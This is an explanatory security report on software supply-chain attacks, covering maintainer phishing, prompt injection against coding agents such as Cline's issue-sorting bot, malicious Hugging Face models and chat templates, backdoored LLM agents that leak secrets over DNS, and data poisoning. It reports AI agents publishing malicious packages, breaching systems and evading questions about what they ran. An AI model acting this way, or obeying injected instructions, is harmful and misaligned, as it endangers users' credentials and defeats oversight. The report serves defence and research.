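A phishing-resistant login key would have defeated TA419's page. The key may be a small USB device or a passkey stored on a phone or laptop. It proves the user's identity by signing a message from the website, but only at the web address where the user registered it. The browser supplies the true address, so drawing a fake Microsoft window on the page doesn't help the attacker. A one-time code isn't tied to an address, so it works for anyone who enters it before it expires. Keys would also help maintainers. AWS's *Well-architected best practices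 for software supply chain security* traces the success of the Shai-Hulud worm to phished maintainer credentials.

An account that accepts one-time codes as a fallback can still be phished, because an attacker can collect the code through a fake page. A security key probably would not have protected Saayman, since the trojan was on a computer where he was already logged in. Some services can tie a session to one device, which makes a copied cookie useless elsewhere, but malware on that device can still act as the user.

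npm could reduce this risk by demanding a fresh touch of the key for every release, with no exemption for old tokens. An intruder would then have to wait for the maintainer to publish something, or trick him a second time.

### Separate machines for untrusted code

The most effective protection against a malicious coding test is to run it on a computer that holds nothing worth stealing, such as a spare laptop or a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that the developer deletes afterwards. Larsen and colleagues recommend isolating development work in containers and moving secrets out of plain files, so that a malicious package can't simply read them.

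Running untrusted code in a virtual machine only helps if the developer recognises the code as untrusted. Saayman thought he was updating his meeting software, and few people would open a virtual machine for that. It would be safer for someone who maintains a library as popular as Axios to isolate publishing instead, using one computer only for releases and another for calls, email and job applications.

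A clean test run is also weak evidence that a project is safe. AWS finds that malware increasingly checks for signs of a real developer's machine, such as a plausible user name and a history of files, and stays inactive if it doesn't find them. A developer who tests a project in an isolated environment, sees nothing wrong and then copies it to a work laptop is no longer protected. PolinRider's altered commits are even harder to guard against because they appear in projects the developer already trusts.

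### Checking through a second channel

Checking a sender's identity requires contact details that did not come from the suspicious message. TA419's targets could have exposed the deception by calling Lynne Parker's office or writing to an Anthropic address they had found themselves. Saayman's contact by email, Slack and video call felt like three confirmations, but the attackers controlled all three channels. Messaging the real founder through the company's own website would probably have ended the attack.

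Confirming an invitation through a second channel is less useful against a recruiter from an invented company, because the attackers also own the company's website and telephone number. It can also fail if an attacker has taken over a real colleague's account and the check goes to another account on the same infected computer. People also skip the check because it can seem rude and most invitations are genuine. Developers may find it easier to follow a narrower rule of never installing anything in response to a prompt in a meeting and getting updates only from the program's own menu or its maker's site.

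### Help for lone maintainers

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, has since warned that unidentified attackers are targeting other open-source developers with methods similar to those used on Saayman, according to Help Net Security's *Social engineering attacks on open source developers are escalating*. Many of these developers are volunteers with no security team to ask for advice.

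AWS says that it and other organisations have jointly put $12.5 million into defending open-source software from AI-driven attacks, and that in 2026 it helped launch Akrites, an initiative with the Linux Foundation for the same purpose. Money can pay for login keys, a separate publishing computer and time to review changes, but a convincing call can still fool a maintainer. The sum is also small relative to the number of packages that companies rely on.

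Adding a second maintainer can help protect a project, but XZ Utils shows the risk of giving publishing rights to whoever offers to help. Axios had a second maintainer, DigitalBrainJS, who responded within about an hour and a half of the first malicious release but lacked the power to stop the attack. Registries could let projects give trusted people the right to freeze all releases without the right to publish any. An impostor could use that right to cause a nuisance, but not to spread malware. DigitalBrainJS could have used it at 01:38, about an hour and a half before npm removed the packages.

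## Attacks through AI coding agents

Many projects now use coding agents, which read text from strangers, run commands and can often access credentials. An attacker who wants a project's publishing token can therefore try to deceive its agent instead of its maintainer.

At the leading laboratories, agents do most of the programming. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Bloom Security found that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting transitive dependencies (Adebayo, 2026, *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*). Bloom sells protection and has a reason to stress the risk, but even a fraction of 350 is more than most people would check by hand.

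AI coding agents often run install commands without asking anyone, so developers lose the chance to notice a misspelt package name or an unfamiliar web address.

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as a single stream of text, and can mistake one for the other. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or a bug report. The model may then carry them out with whatever access its user has given it.

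### How an issue title could expose Cline's publishing token

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its developers set up a separate agent, based on Claude, to sort issues on the project's GitHub page. An issue is a public bug report or request, and anyone with a free account can open one. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the sorting agent could also run commands on the temporary machine that GitHub provided for the job.

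The workflow copied each issue's title directly into the agent's instructions, much as the Ultralytics workflow had copied a branch name into a command. Adnan Khan, whose cache-poisoning script the Ultralytics attacker had reused, noticed the danger within days. In *Clinejection*, he describes testing the attack on a copy of the repository. In every attempt, a planted title caused Claude to install a package he had chosen, and the package's setup script ran before the model could inspect it.

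Cline had limited the workflow's permissions, so the sorting agent could not change the code or read the publishing tokens. But the workflow shared GitHub's build cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who controlled the sorting job could poison the cache, as the TanStack attacker later did, and steal the nightly workflow's tokens. Those tokens could also publish ordinary releases, because the two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tie a token to a publisher rather than a product, and Cline used the same npm package for nightly and ordinary releases.

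Khan reported all this privately on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. Cline acted only after he published his findings on 9 February, removing the workflow within 30 minutes. It also began replacing its credentials but deleted the wrong npm token. The management page it used to check showed no active tokens because the page did not list the exposed one. The next day, someone anonymously told Khan that they held working Cline credentials. He told Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything.

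At 3:26 a.m. California time on 17 February, somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The release left the program itself unchanged and added only a setup script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program that Cline's users had not asked for. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. The company found no malicious code and no other unauthorised release, but the setup script could just as easily have installed a credential stealer.

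Nobody has proved that this person got the token through an issue title. Khan found failed nightly runs from 31 January to 3 February with signs typical of his own public cache-poisoning tool, which is good evidence that somebody had tampered with the cache. He calls the sorting agent the most obvious way in, but could not confirm that it was the route used.

Cline has since removed the sorting agent and stopped using permanent npm tokens, as well as the cache in workflows that publish. After revoking a credential, it now tests that credential to confirm it no longer works. GitHub's June 2026 restriction on the cache should also make the middle step of the attack much harder.

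### Nx malware that used the victim's own agents

In the Nx attack of August 2025, the attackers used AI agents after breaking in. Nx is a build tool with about six million installs a week. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) explains that the attackers opened a pull request with commands in its title, and a workflow ran them. This eventually gave the attackers the project's npm token, which they used on 26 August to publish malicious versions of several Nx packages.

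A setup script in these packages searched each victim's computer for keys and other secrets. According to Okta's *The s1ngularity attack*, the script also checked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and prompted any it found to do the searching. Intruders have long preferred trusted programs already on a machine to tools of their own, and a coding agent is one such program. A request in plain English also gives a malware scanner less code to recognise. It is unclear how much the agents contributed, since Strumpflohner writes only that the malware "attempted to use" them.

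The script uploaded what it found to public GitHub repositories, where other criminals could read it. Wiz researchers documented more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and about 20,000 leaked files, according to BeyondMachines. Strumpflohner says the packages were available for four hours, while Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, says just over five.

The TanStack worm later added itself to Claude Code's settings, so that starting the agent restarted the malware. Neither this nor the Nx method requires a flaw in the model. An agent that runs with its user's permissions can open whatever the user can, so the Nx method would have found little on a machine with no keys in plaintext files.

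### Traps in a project's documentation

An attacker can also leave the agent alone and edit the setup instructions of a project it will work on. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, tested this on nine combinations of a model and a harness, the program that carries out the model's commands. They asked each agent to set up projects that contained a trap, and counted a success only if the agent avoided or flagged the trap before installing anything. Results for four of the combinations show the pattern:

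| Trap | Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | Opus 4.8 in Copilot | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Cursor (automatic model choice) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Obvious misspelling of a package name | 30/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 |
| Plausible variant, such as azurecore for azure-core | 30/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 | 2/30 |
| Extra index hidden in a requirements file | 10/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Version with a known vulnerability | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |

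The agents were good at spotting suspicious package names but poor at spotting suspicious package sources. Bagmar and Saraf suspect this reflects the training data, since security advisories are full of misspelt package names, while an extra package index is usually legitimate. The extra-index setting also let the fake torchtriton package into PyTorch's nightly build.

The harness, the program through which the model runs, mattered as much as the model. When the documentation pointed to an untrusted registry on the developer's own machine, Opus 4.8 caught it in all ten runs in Claude Code, which pauses before running a command, but in only 9 of 30 in Copilot. When the untrusted registry was on the internet, Sonnet 4.6 caught it in none of ten runs in Claude Code but in all ten in Copilot, whose built-in instructions stress security. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a model that behaved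 safely in one harness will do so in another.

The model was often able to detect the attack but failed to do so in time. Sonnet 4.6 installed a malicious package in all ten runs. When the researchers then asked it for a quick security review, it identified the package every time, but the malicious code had already run.

Bagmar and Saraf built a small program that checks a package's name, source and version before the install command runs. It caught 10 of 11 traps, missing only a fake error message that recommended a package, which every model had refused to install. They built the program with these traps in mind, so it would probably do worse against an attacker who knew how it worked. It also checks only install commands, but agents often write a dependency directly into a project file. *YUL* (2026) describes a tool that checks the change at that point.

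### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, even when no attacker has prompted them to. An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, collect the package names it invents, and publish malware under those names. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large measurement of how often AI models invent package names. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, using questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and tasks based on popular packages, and looked up every package the models named. On average, 5.2 per cent of the names from commercial models and 21.7 per cent of those from open models did not exist. They also repeated 500 prompts that had produced an invented name ten times each.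 The same name came back all ten times in 43 per cent of cases and never came back in 39 per cent. Names that recur every time are predictable enough for an attacker to register.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked five newer models the same questions, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V3.2, which has downloadable weights. They invented between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages they mentioned. The best of them did no better than the best model of 2024, though DeepSeek no longer lagged behind the commercial models. The comparison with 2024 is rough, because Churilov took the package names from the generated answers and code, whereas Spracklen and colleagues also asked each model to list the packages it needed.

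Small models invent packages much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average package hallucination rate of 24.7 per cent for Python across eight models, and one with 1.5 billion parameters invented nearly half of its packages. Giving the models retrieved package information cut the average to 11.5 per cent.

All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, so one malicious package could catch users of several companies' models. Outsiders can't register some of these names because the registries reserve or forbid them. Churilov's original list of shared names was accidentally public for six months, but attackers apparently didn't use it. About 1 per cent of all the invented names were registered in that time, and the rate was the same for published and unpublished names, though this comparison could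 have detected only a large effect. At least one of the registered packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names of malicious packages that the registries had previously removed.

These studies measured single answers, whereas a coding agent that invents a package name can recover when the installation fails because the package doesn't exist. In one control test by Bagmar and Saraf, all seven models worked out the right package from a project's code in every run, but the test involved only Celery, a well-known package whose name already appeared in the code. If an attacker has registered the invented name, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no warning.

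A Claude model has also used a missing package to carry out an attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which a fictional company's setup instructions named a package that wasn't on PyPI. Anthropic had told the model, Claude Mythos 5, that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The model published a malicious package under that name, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. In July Anthropic mainly blamed the faulty setup, but in September it judged the model's behaviour misaligned because the model had acted recklessly and explained away strong evidence that the internet was real.

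### What the defences cost in speed

Some restrictions have almost no downside. An agent that sorts bug reports rarely needs to run commands, and Cline could have let its agent read and label issues without letting it do so. Tokens with narrow permissions don't slow anyone down either once they are set up. Khan advised Cline to publish its nightly versions from a separate account under separate names, which would have made a stolen nightly token useless against ordinary users. LiteLLM's agent platform also didn't need an owner's token.

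Many developers run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent's commands can reach. The agent can work at full speed there, and malware that steals credentials will find few to take. The sandbox is still vulnerable through the connections the agent needs to do its work. Cline's sorting agent, for example, ran on a temporary machine with few rights, but the shared cache still linked it to the release.

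A list of approved packages would keep out invented names and unknown sources, but the agent would have to stop whenever it needed a package that isn't on it. Someone who has to approve hundreds of packages a month will soon stop reading the requests. It would be more practical to let agents install established packages from one trusted registry, in versions at least a few days old, and have a person review the rest. The minimum age is essential because LiteLLM and Axios would have been on almost any approved list.

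Human approval is more useful for releases than for installations, because releases are much rarer. Nx now requires a person to confirm each release with a second factor. This would have stopped whoever held Cline's npm token, if npm refused releases made with the token alone. It works less well against a poisoned cache, because the person approving the release sees only clean source code. Maintainers also have to keep the rule when they are under pressure to publish faster. LiteLLM relaxed its own approval rule in the week of the October attack.

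There is little evidence on how well most of these measures work. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and found 660 pairings of an attack with a proposed safeguard. Researchers had directly tested only 278 of them, and strong protection was uncommon.

### Agents that find malicious packages

Defenders use the same abilities. Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025) report in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* that Socket's AI scanner flagged the malicious Nx packages. The FutureSearch engineer who raised the alarm about LiteLLM in March had help from Claude Code. In some of Bagmar and Saraf's tests, Opus 4.8 downloaded a suspect package without installing it, unpacked it and found code that would have sent out the user's keys. An agent could check every dependency this way, which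 few developers would do even for one.

Such a review must happen before installation, and the reviewer needs protection too. One of the 15 systems that ran Claude's package belonged to a security company and installed PyPI packages to scan them for malware. The package stole credentials from the scanner, and the model used those credentials to get into the company's database.

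## Malicious models on public model hubs

Anyone can publish models on Hugging Face or packages on PyPI, and attackers do both. A downloaded model can cause harm in three ways, and most checks cover only one of them: loading it may run hidden code, the files that come with the weights may contain malicious instructions, or the weights may encode harmful behavior learned in training.

### Why loading a model can run code

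Python programs often save data with a built-in module called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and some of those instructions make Python call a function named in the file. Model files use this for harmless work, such as reshaping a row of numbers into a grid of weights. But an attacker can name a function that runs system commands, and Python will call it when someone loads the file.

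*Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog found malicious pickle files on public hubs in 2024. In 2025 another company, ReversingLabs, found two Hugging Face models that opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine that lets the attacker type commands on it, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*.

Hugging Face scans uploaded files itself and uses scanners from JFrog, Protect AI and VirusTotal. A pickle scanner reads a file's instructions without running them and looks for functions that a model shouldn't need. It can miss a dangerous function that isn't on its list, or fail on a file it can't read. The makers of the two models that ReversingLabs found put the malicious instructions first and left the rest of the file broken. Python runs pickle instructions one at a time, so it ran the malicious ones before it reached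 the error, but the scanner failed because it required a valid file. *ShadowPickle* (2026) describes other ways to get past such scanners.

On 30 March 2026, researchers found a supposed copy of Qwen2, a language model from Alibaba, that contained no weights, only a 10-kilobyte pickle file that opened a reverse shell to a rented Amazon server. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the model had been available for three days and downloaded 108 times. Each of the hub's scanners had either found no issue or not yet finished. A real language model usually takes up gigabytes, so the size alone should have looked suspicious.

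Hugging Face removed the model within two days, according to *I Don't Care How You Hide It* (2026). The paper proposes detecting malicious models by monitoring what they do when they run. This monitoring is harder to evade than a list of forbidden functions, but a malicious model could stay inactive during tests, as some malicious packages do.

### Safetensors and the code beside it

The safetensors format stores only the weights and a short description of how they are arranged. It has no instruction for calling a function, so a safetensors file can't run code the way a pickle file can.

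A repository can still contain a Python program next to its safetensors file. Some models have unusual designs that the standard libraries don't support, so their makers supply the missing code. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs this code only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) treats running such code as a critical security concern on several hubs.

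Attackers exploited this setting in autumn 2026. Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, most aimed at people who run models on GPU servers, according to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). The most popular was listed as a small Qwen2 model but contained only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner. Hugging Face's scanners looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, so they missed the script, which was ordinary Python code.

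That repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, but the attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000, which suggests that far fewer machines than that ran the miner for long. Pluto saw nine machines, probably from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

In November JFrog caught an AI agent publishing similar models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how the agent uploaded a credential stealer disguised as a version of Llama, Meta's open model. Fourteen seconds later the malware ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's keys. JFrog found no other victims, but the case suggests that publishing such models now takes little human work.

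Leaving `trust_remote_code` off would have blocked the code in the fake Qwen2 models, but the setting itself has had flaws. In June 2026, Pluto disclosed a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library that let a model's configuration file run code even with the setting off, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). SecurityBrief Asia's *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026) reports that it affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x. A month later, Mascellino's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (2026) reported three flaws with a similar effect in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators. Teams therefore need to keep these libraries up to date as well as leave the setting off.

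Sometimes the attacker simply asks the user to run the malware. In May 2026 a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied the description of a real OpenAI model almost word for word and included a program that installed a credential stealer on Windows. It had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that HiddenLayer thought the figures were almost certainly inflated to make the repository look legitimate. A model's popularity on a hub is therefore poor evidence that it is safe.

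### Instructions hidden around the weights

Many people run open models on their own computers from GGUF files, which combine the weights with a chat template. The template is a short program that formats each conversation as input for the model. Anyone who edits it can add instructions that the user never sees.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November, which found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads in total. Two came from an account called Mir2k and had a Windows remote access trojan appended after the weights, in a part of the file that GGUF loaders do not read. At first, nothing would have started the trojan. On the day of the scan, the attacker changed the templates so that the models began every answer with a command. If the user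 ran that command, it extracted and started the trojan.

The other three models targeted coding agents. When the user's message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, so it found about one malicious model per 45,000 repositories. The true rate is probably higher, since a scan detects only the techniques it checks for and misses models the hub has already removed. The rate is also likely to be higher among unofficial "uncensored" models, which is how ThreatRoundup describes all five malicious models.

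The safetensors loader rejects files with extra bytes, so an attacker can't hide a trojan after the weights. But Düzgün points out that models in this format also have chat templates, stored in a separate file, and an attacker can poison those in the same way.

Many applications also have a wrapper, which is code that prepares each prompt and formats the answer for the user. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) altered a wrapper and its settings file so that together they changed a model's answers. The wrapper acted only if a hidden marker in its code matched a coded value in the settings, so the condition was not visible in either file alone. The attack did not change the model's weights, and the researchers tested it on 15 systems.

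This attack is somewhat impractical because the wrapper also needs a secret key that the published files don't contain. Somebody has to supply the key on the machine where the application runs, and an attacker who can do that probably has easier options. A simpler malicious wrapper would need no key, but a careful reader could find the malicious code. Teams can avoid both attacks by writing their own wrapper, which is usually a small job.

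### Malicious software around an untouched model

An attacker can also tamper with the runtime, the software that carries out a model's calculations, without changing anything in the repository. Runtimes accept extensions from other companies because no single developer can support every chip. For speed, these extensions work directly on the numbers in memory.

Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *(A)iSpy*, built a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, which is widely used to run models and can also train them. The extension detected training images with an invisible mark and strengthened their effect on the model. A single marked image, which would have had almost no effect in normal training, was then enough to create a backdoor that worked more than 97 per cent of the time on three standard image datasets.

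The extension could also steal training settings, such as the learning rate, that developers spend weeks of computing time finding. It hid these settings in the finished weights or in the model's answers to certain questions, so there was no suspicious connection for a firewall to detect. The researchers recovered the settings without errors from all 19 combinations of model and dataset they tried.

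Five malware scanners failed to flag the extension, mainly because they had no rules for this kind of attack. Package signing wouldn't help either if the malicious publisher signed the package. But the attacker first has to get the extension installed, and by then an ordinary credential stealer is easier to write. ONNX Runtime also gave the extension unusually broad access. PyTorch exposes less to extensions, though other code in the same program can reach much of the same data.

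*DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on an even smaller part of image generators, the random-number generator. These models start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. With fixed settings, the noise and the user's prompt determine the picture, so a malicious package that replaces the random-number generator can control it. When the attacker knew the prompt in advance, the model produced exactly the intended image in all 100 trials. With an unknown prompt, the attacker could only push the result in a general direction.

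The paper calls the attack inherently undetectable, which is too strong. A user who got the same picture twice would notice, and comparing the installed library with its official version would reveal the change. The proposed defence, a quantum random-number generator, seems excessive. It works because the noise comes from outside the compromised function, so an ordinary generator in clean software would work too.

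### Abandoned account names

Programs usually fetch a model by its account and name, such as `DentalAI/toothfAIry`, an invented example from *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025). If DentalAI deletes its account, a stranger can register the account name and upload another model called `toothfAIry`. Every program that fetches `DentalAI/toothfAIry` then gets the stranger's model.

Programs fail while the model is missing, which usually gives some warning. There is no warning if DentalAI first moved the model to a new account, because Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one. Programs keep working until somebody registers the old name, which ends the redirect.

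Saraf and Balassiano found that two cloud services offering Hugging Face models, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, still listed models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. They registered some of the deleted account names, uploaded models containing a reverse shell and gained access to the machines that ran them. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. After they told Google in February 2025, it started scanning daily for orphaned models.

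Hosted apps have a related weakness, because somebody else can sometimes take over a deleted app's address. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) counted 5,069 app deletions on Hugging Face in 30 days and found nine outside websites that embedded a deleted app whose address could be taken over.

Pinning a model to an exact commit prevents the swap, because the stranger's repository won't contain that commit and the download fails. Keeping a private copy also protects the team if the original disappears.

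An intruder inside the hub could change files that would still appear under their real owners' names. An AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and the company later published a detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Hugging Face had seen no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

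### From BadNets to an agent that steals secrets

A repository can have clean files, a harmless template and a genuine publisher's name, and still contain a model that someone trained to misbehave. Gu and colleagues established the idea with their BadNets experiments, first published in 2017. They trained an image classifier that recognised normal street signs correctly but read a stop sign with a small sticker as a speed limit sign. Ordinary accuracy tests could not reveal this because the test images had no stickers.

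A language model that works as an agent can take harmful actions as well as give wrong answers. Haryati and Zychlinski of JFrog trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, to steal a secret the first time it had access to a command line. They distributed the behaviour as a LoRA adapter, a small file that adjusts an existing model's weights. Training took about three hours on one Apple computer.

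The training examples taught the model to behave like an ordinary chatbot unless it could run commands. If it could, it used its first turn to read a secret from the environment variables and send it out in DNS queries, as the fake torchtriton package had done, and then answered the user's question normally. The secrets were fake, and the researchers controlled the server that received them.

They tested the model in nine environments with five ways of calling tools:

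| Situation | Tests | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| Command line, secret and network available, including four with a faulty local DNS server | 25 | The model sent the secret |
| Secret, lookup program or network missing | 15 | The command failed quietly |
| No command line | 5 | The model did nothing unusual |

The original Qwen3-8B never tried to steal anything in 24 comparison tests. The altered model did as well as the original on a short set of ordinary tasks, so its performance on them would have given a user no reason to suspect it.

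The model ran commands to steal the secret in all 20 trials, even though system prompts told it not to run any. When asked directly what it had run, its answer was evasive every time. In five of six tool formats, it also sent the secret through a firewall that allowed only DNS traffic.

The experiment covered only one small model, one agent program and six opening messages, and the model looked for a single secret whose name the researchers had chosen. The model always used the same command, so a defender who knew that command could search for it. The model acted in only two of nine environments when the tool format was absent from its training. A DNS server that accepted only approved addresses blocked the theft completely and recorded the attempt.

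Related experiments suggest that the basic method can be reproduced. Haryati and Zychlinski describe SilentCall, a model that behaved normally until the date reached a chosen year and then stole credentials in at least 99.6 per cent of triggered requests. The company ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 training a model that stole credentials through OpenAI's Codex agent after a trigger phrase. These are all demonstrations by researchers. There is no public evidence that criminals have used such a model against a real company, and they can currently steal the same credentials with a few lines of Python.

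### What testing can and cannot establish

A file scanner looks for code, so it had nothing to find in the JFrog model's adapter, which contained only weights. Researchers are working on ways to find suspicious patterns in weights or in a model's internal activity, but no method can yet certify that an unfamiliar model is clean.

Behavioural tests have to include the trigger. Thousands of questions in a chat window would not have exposed the JFrog model, but a single run with a command line, a fake key and a logged DNS server would have.

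A tester who tries 3,000 typical inputs and sees no bad behaviour can be fairly confident that any trigger appears in fewer than one typical input in 1,000. If the trigger appeared in one in 1,000, the chance of missing it every time would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. But the attacker can choose a phrase that never occurs in normal use, and no tester can try them all, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word triggers.

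Even people who know about a backdoor can test for it too narrowly. Haryati and Zychlinski's automated check at first passed a version of their model whose backdoor worked only with certain prompts, because they had tested only one style of prompt. Testers should vary the tools, the date, the wording and the stage of the conversation, but a clean result applies only to the conditions they tried.

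Defenders can monitor a model's behaviour without knowing the trigger in advance. Haryati and Zychlinski report that a monitor inspecting each tool call before it ran caught every tested attack by SilentCall, with false alarms in 1.73 per cent of cases. This kind of monitor would be less useful against a backdoor that only changes the model's answers, since there would be no suspicious command to detect.

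### Choosing a model to fine-tune

Suppose a small company wants to fine-tune an open model on its past support cases and then use it as an agent that looks up customers' orders. It has two candidates, the original developer's release and a stranger's version that scores slightly better on a benchmark. The available checks remove different risks:

| Check | Risk it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
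| Follow the link from the developer's own website | Imitations such as the fake Privacy Filter | A compromised developer account |
| Pin an exact commit and keep a private copy | Reused names and later changes such as Mir2k's | Anything malicious in that version |
| Accept only safetensors, with remote code off and libraries up to date | Pickle attacks and Python code in the repository | Unknown flaws in the libraries |
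| Load the model first on an isolated machine with no keys | Theft by code that runs during loading | Malware that waits for a real machine |
| Read the chat template and write the wrapper in-house | Hidden instructions and altered answers | Behaviour in the weights |
| Install only necessary runtime extensions, pinned and from known makers | Imitation packages like the one in *(A)iSpy* | A compromised maker |
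| Test with the real tools, fake keys and logged DNS | Backdoors that respond to ordinary working conditions | Rare or secret triggers |
| Keep keys away from the agent and allow only approved network addresses | Most theft by a backdoor that the tests missed | Wrong or biased answers |

Most of these checks take little effort, and the team should apply them to either model. They make the stranger's code and templates about as safe as the original developer's, but they can't do the same for the stranger's weights. The original developer might also have trained on poisoned data, but it has a reputation to lose, and the stranger may have nothing at stake.

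The team can't count on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor. In the BadNets experiments, a backdoor in a classifier of American street signs survived retraining on Swedish ones, and Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that backdoors in language models can survive safety training. Fine-tuning a tampered model also puts the support cases at risk, because an attacker can design a base model to capture the data later used to fine-tune it, as Feng and Tramèr showed in 2024.

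The company should start from the developer's release, because a slightly better benchmark score isn't worth the extra risk in an agent that handles customers' orders. The stranger's model would be easier to justify in a tool that only suggests labels for support cases and runs without network access, if an employee checks each label.

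## Poisoned training data: web datasets and the 250-document experiment

Using the original developer's release protects a company from tampering by third parties, but the developer may have unknowingly trained on poisoned data. To poison a model this way, an outsider has to get examples into the training set, and needs enough of them to change what the model learns. Most early research assumed the attacker could add examples and studied only their effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two cheap ways to add them.

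### Buying the websites a dataset points to

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses where the images can be found. LAION-400M, for example, has about 400 million addresses, each with a caption, and anyone training on it has to download the images. Sharing the images themselves would be expensive and would raise copyright and privacy problems. But an address may no longer lead to the image that was there when the makers compiled the list.

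When a domain name's holder stops paying for it, the name expires, and anyone can then buy it and put a new image at the old address. The buyer can't change the caption, which is part of the list, but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who made the dataset and the people who later download it see different images.

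They checked ten datasets for expired domains and looked up the prices. In 2023, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. A budget of $1,000 would have bought more:

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% |
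| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | At least 0.12% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | At least 0.61% |

Older datasets are generally more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed. But COYO-700M was exposed on the day it came out, because collecting it took nearly a year and some of the domains lapsed before it was finished.

To test whether such small shares matter, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. The attack made the model misidentify a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time. In a similar test, the attack made the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion classify a chosen picture as indecent more than 90 per cent of the time.

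The attack would also have reached real users. The researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset and answered every request with an error message. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The researchers found no sign that anybody had done this for real. In the CC3M dataset, only one domain had both a new owner and changed images, and it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. The search of LAION-400M was less thorough because the researchers did not have the original images and looked at only a few thousand of the roughly four million domains where images had changed.

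### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site, so developers download its regular snapshots instead. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time is unlikely to reach a training set. But a false edit that is live when a snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor removes it from the site a minute later.

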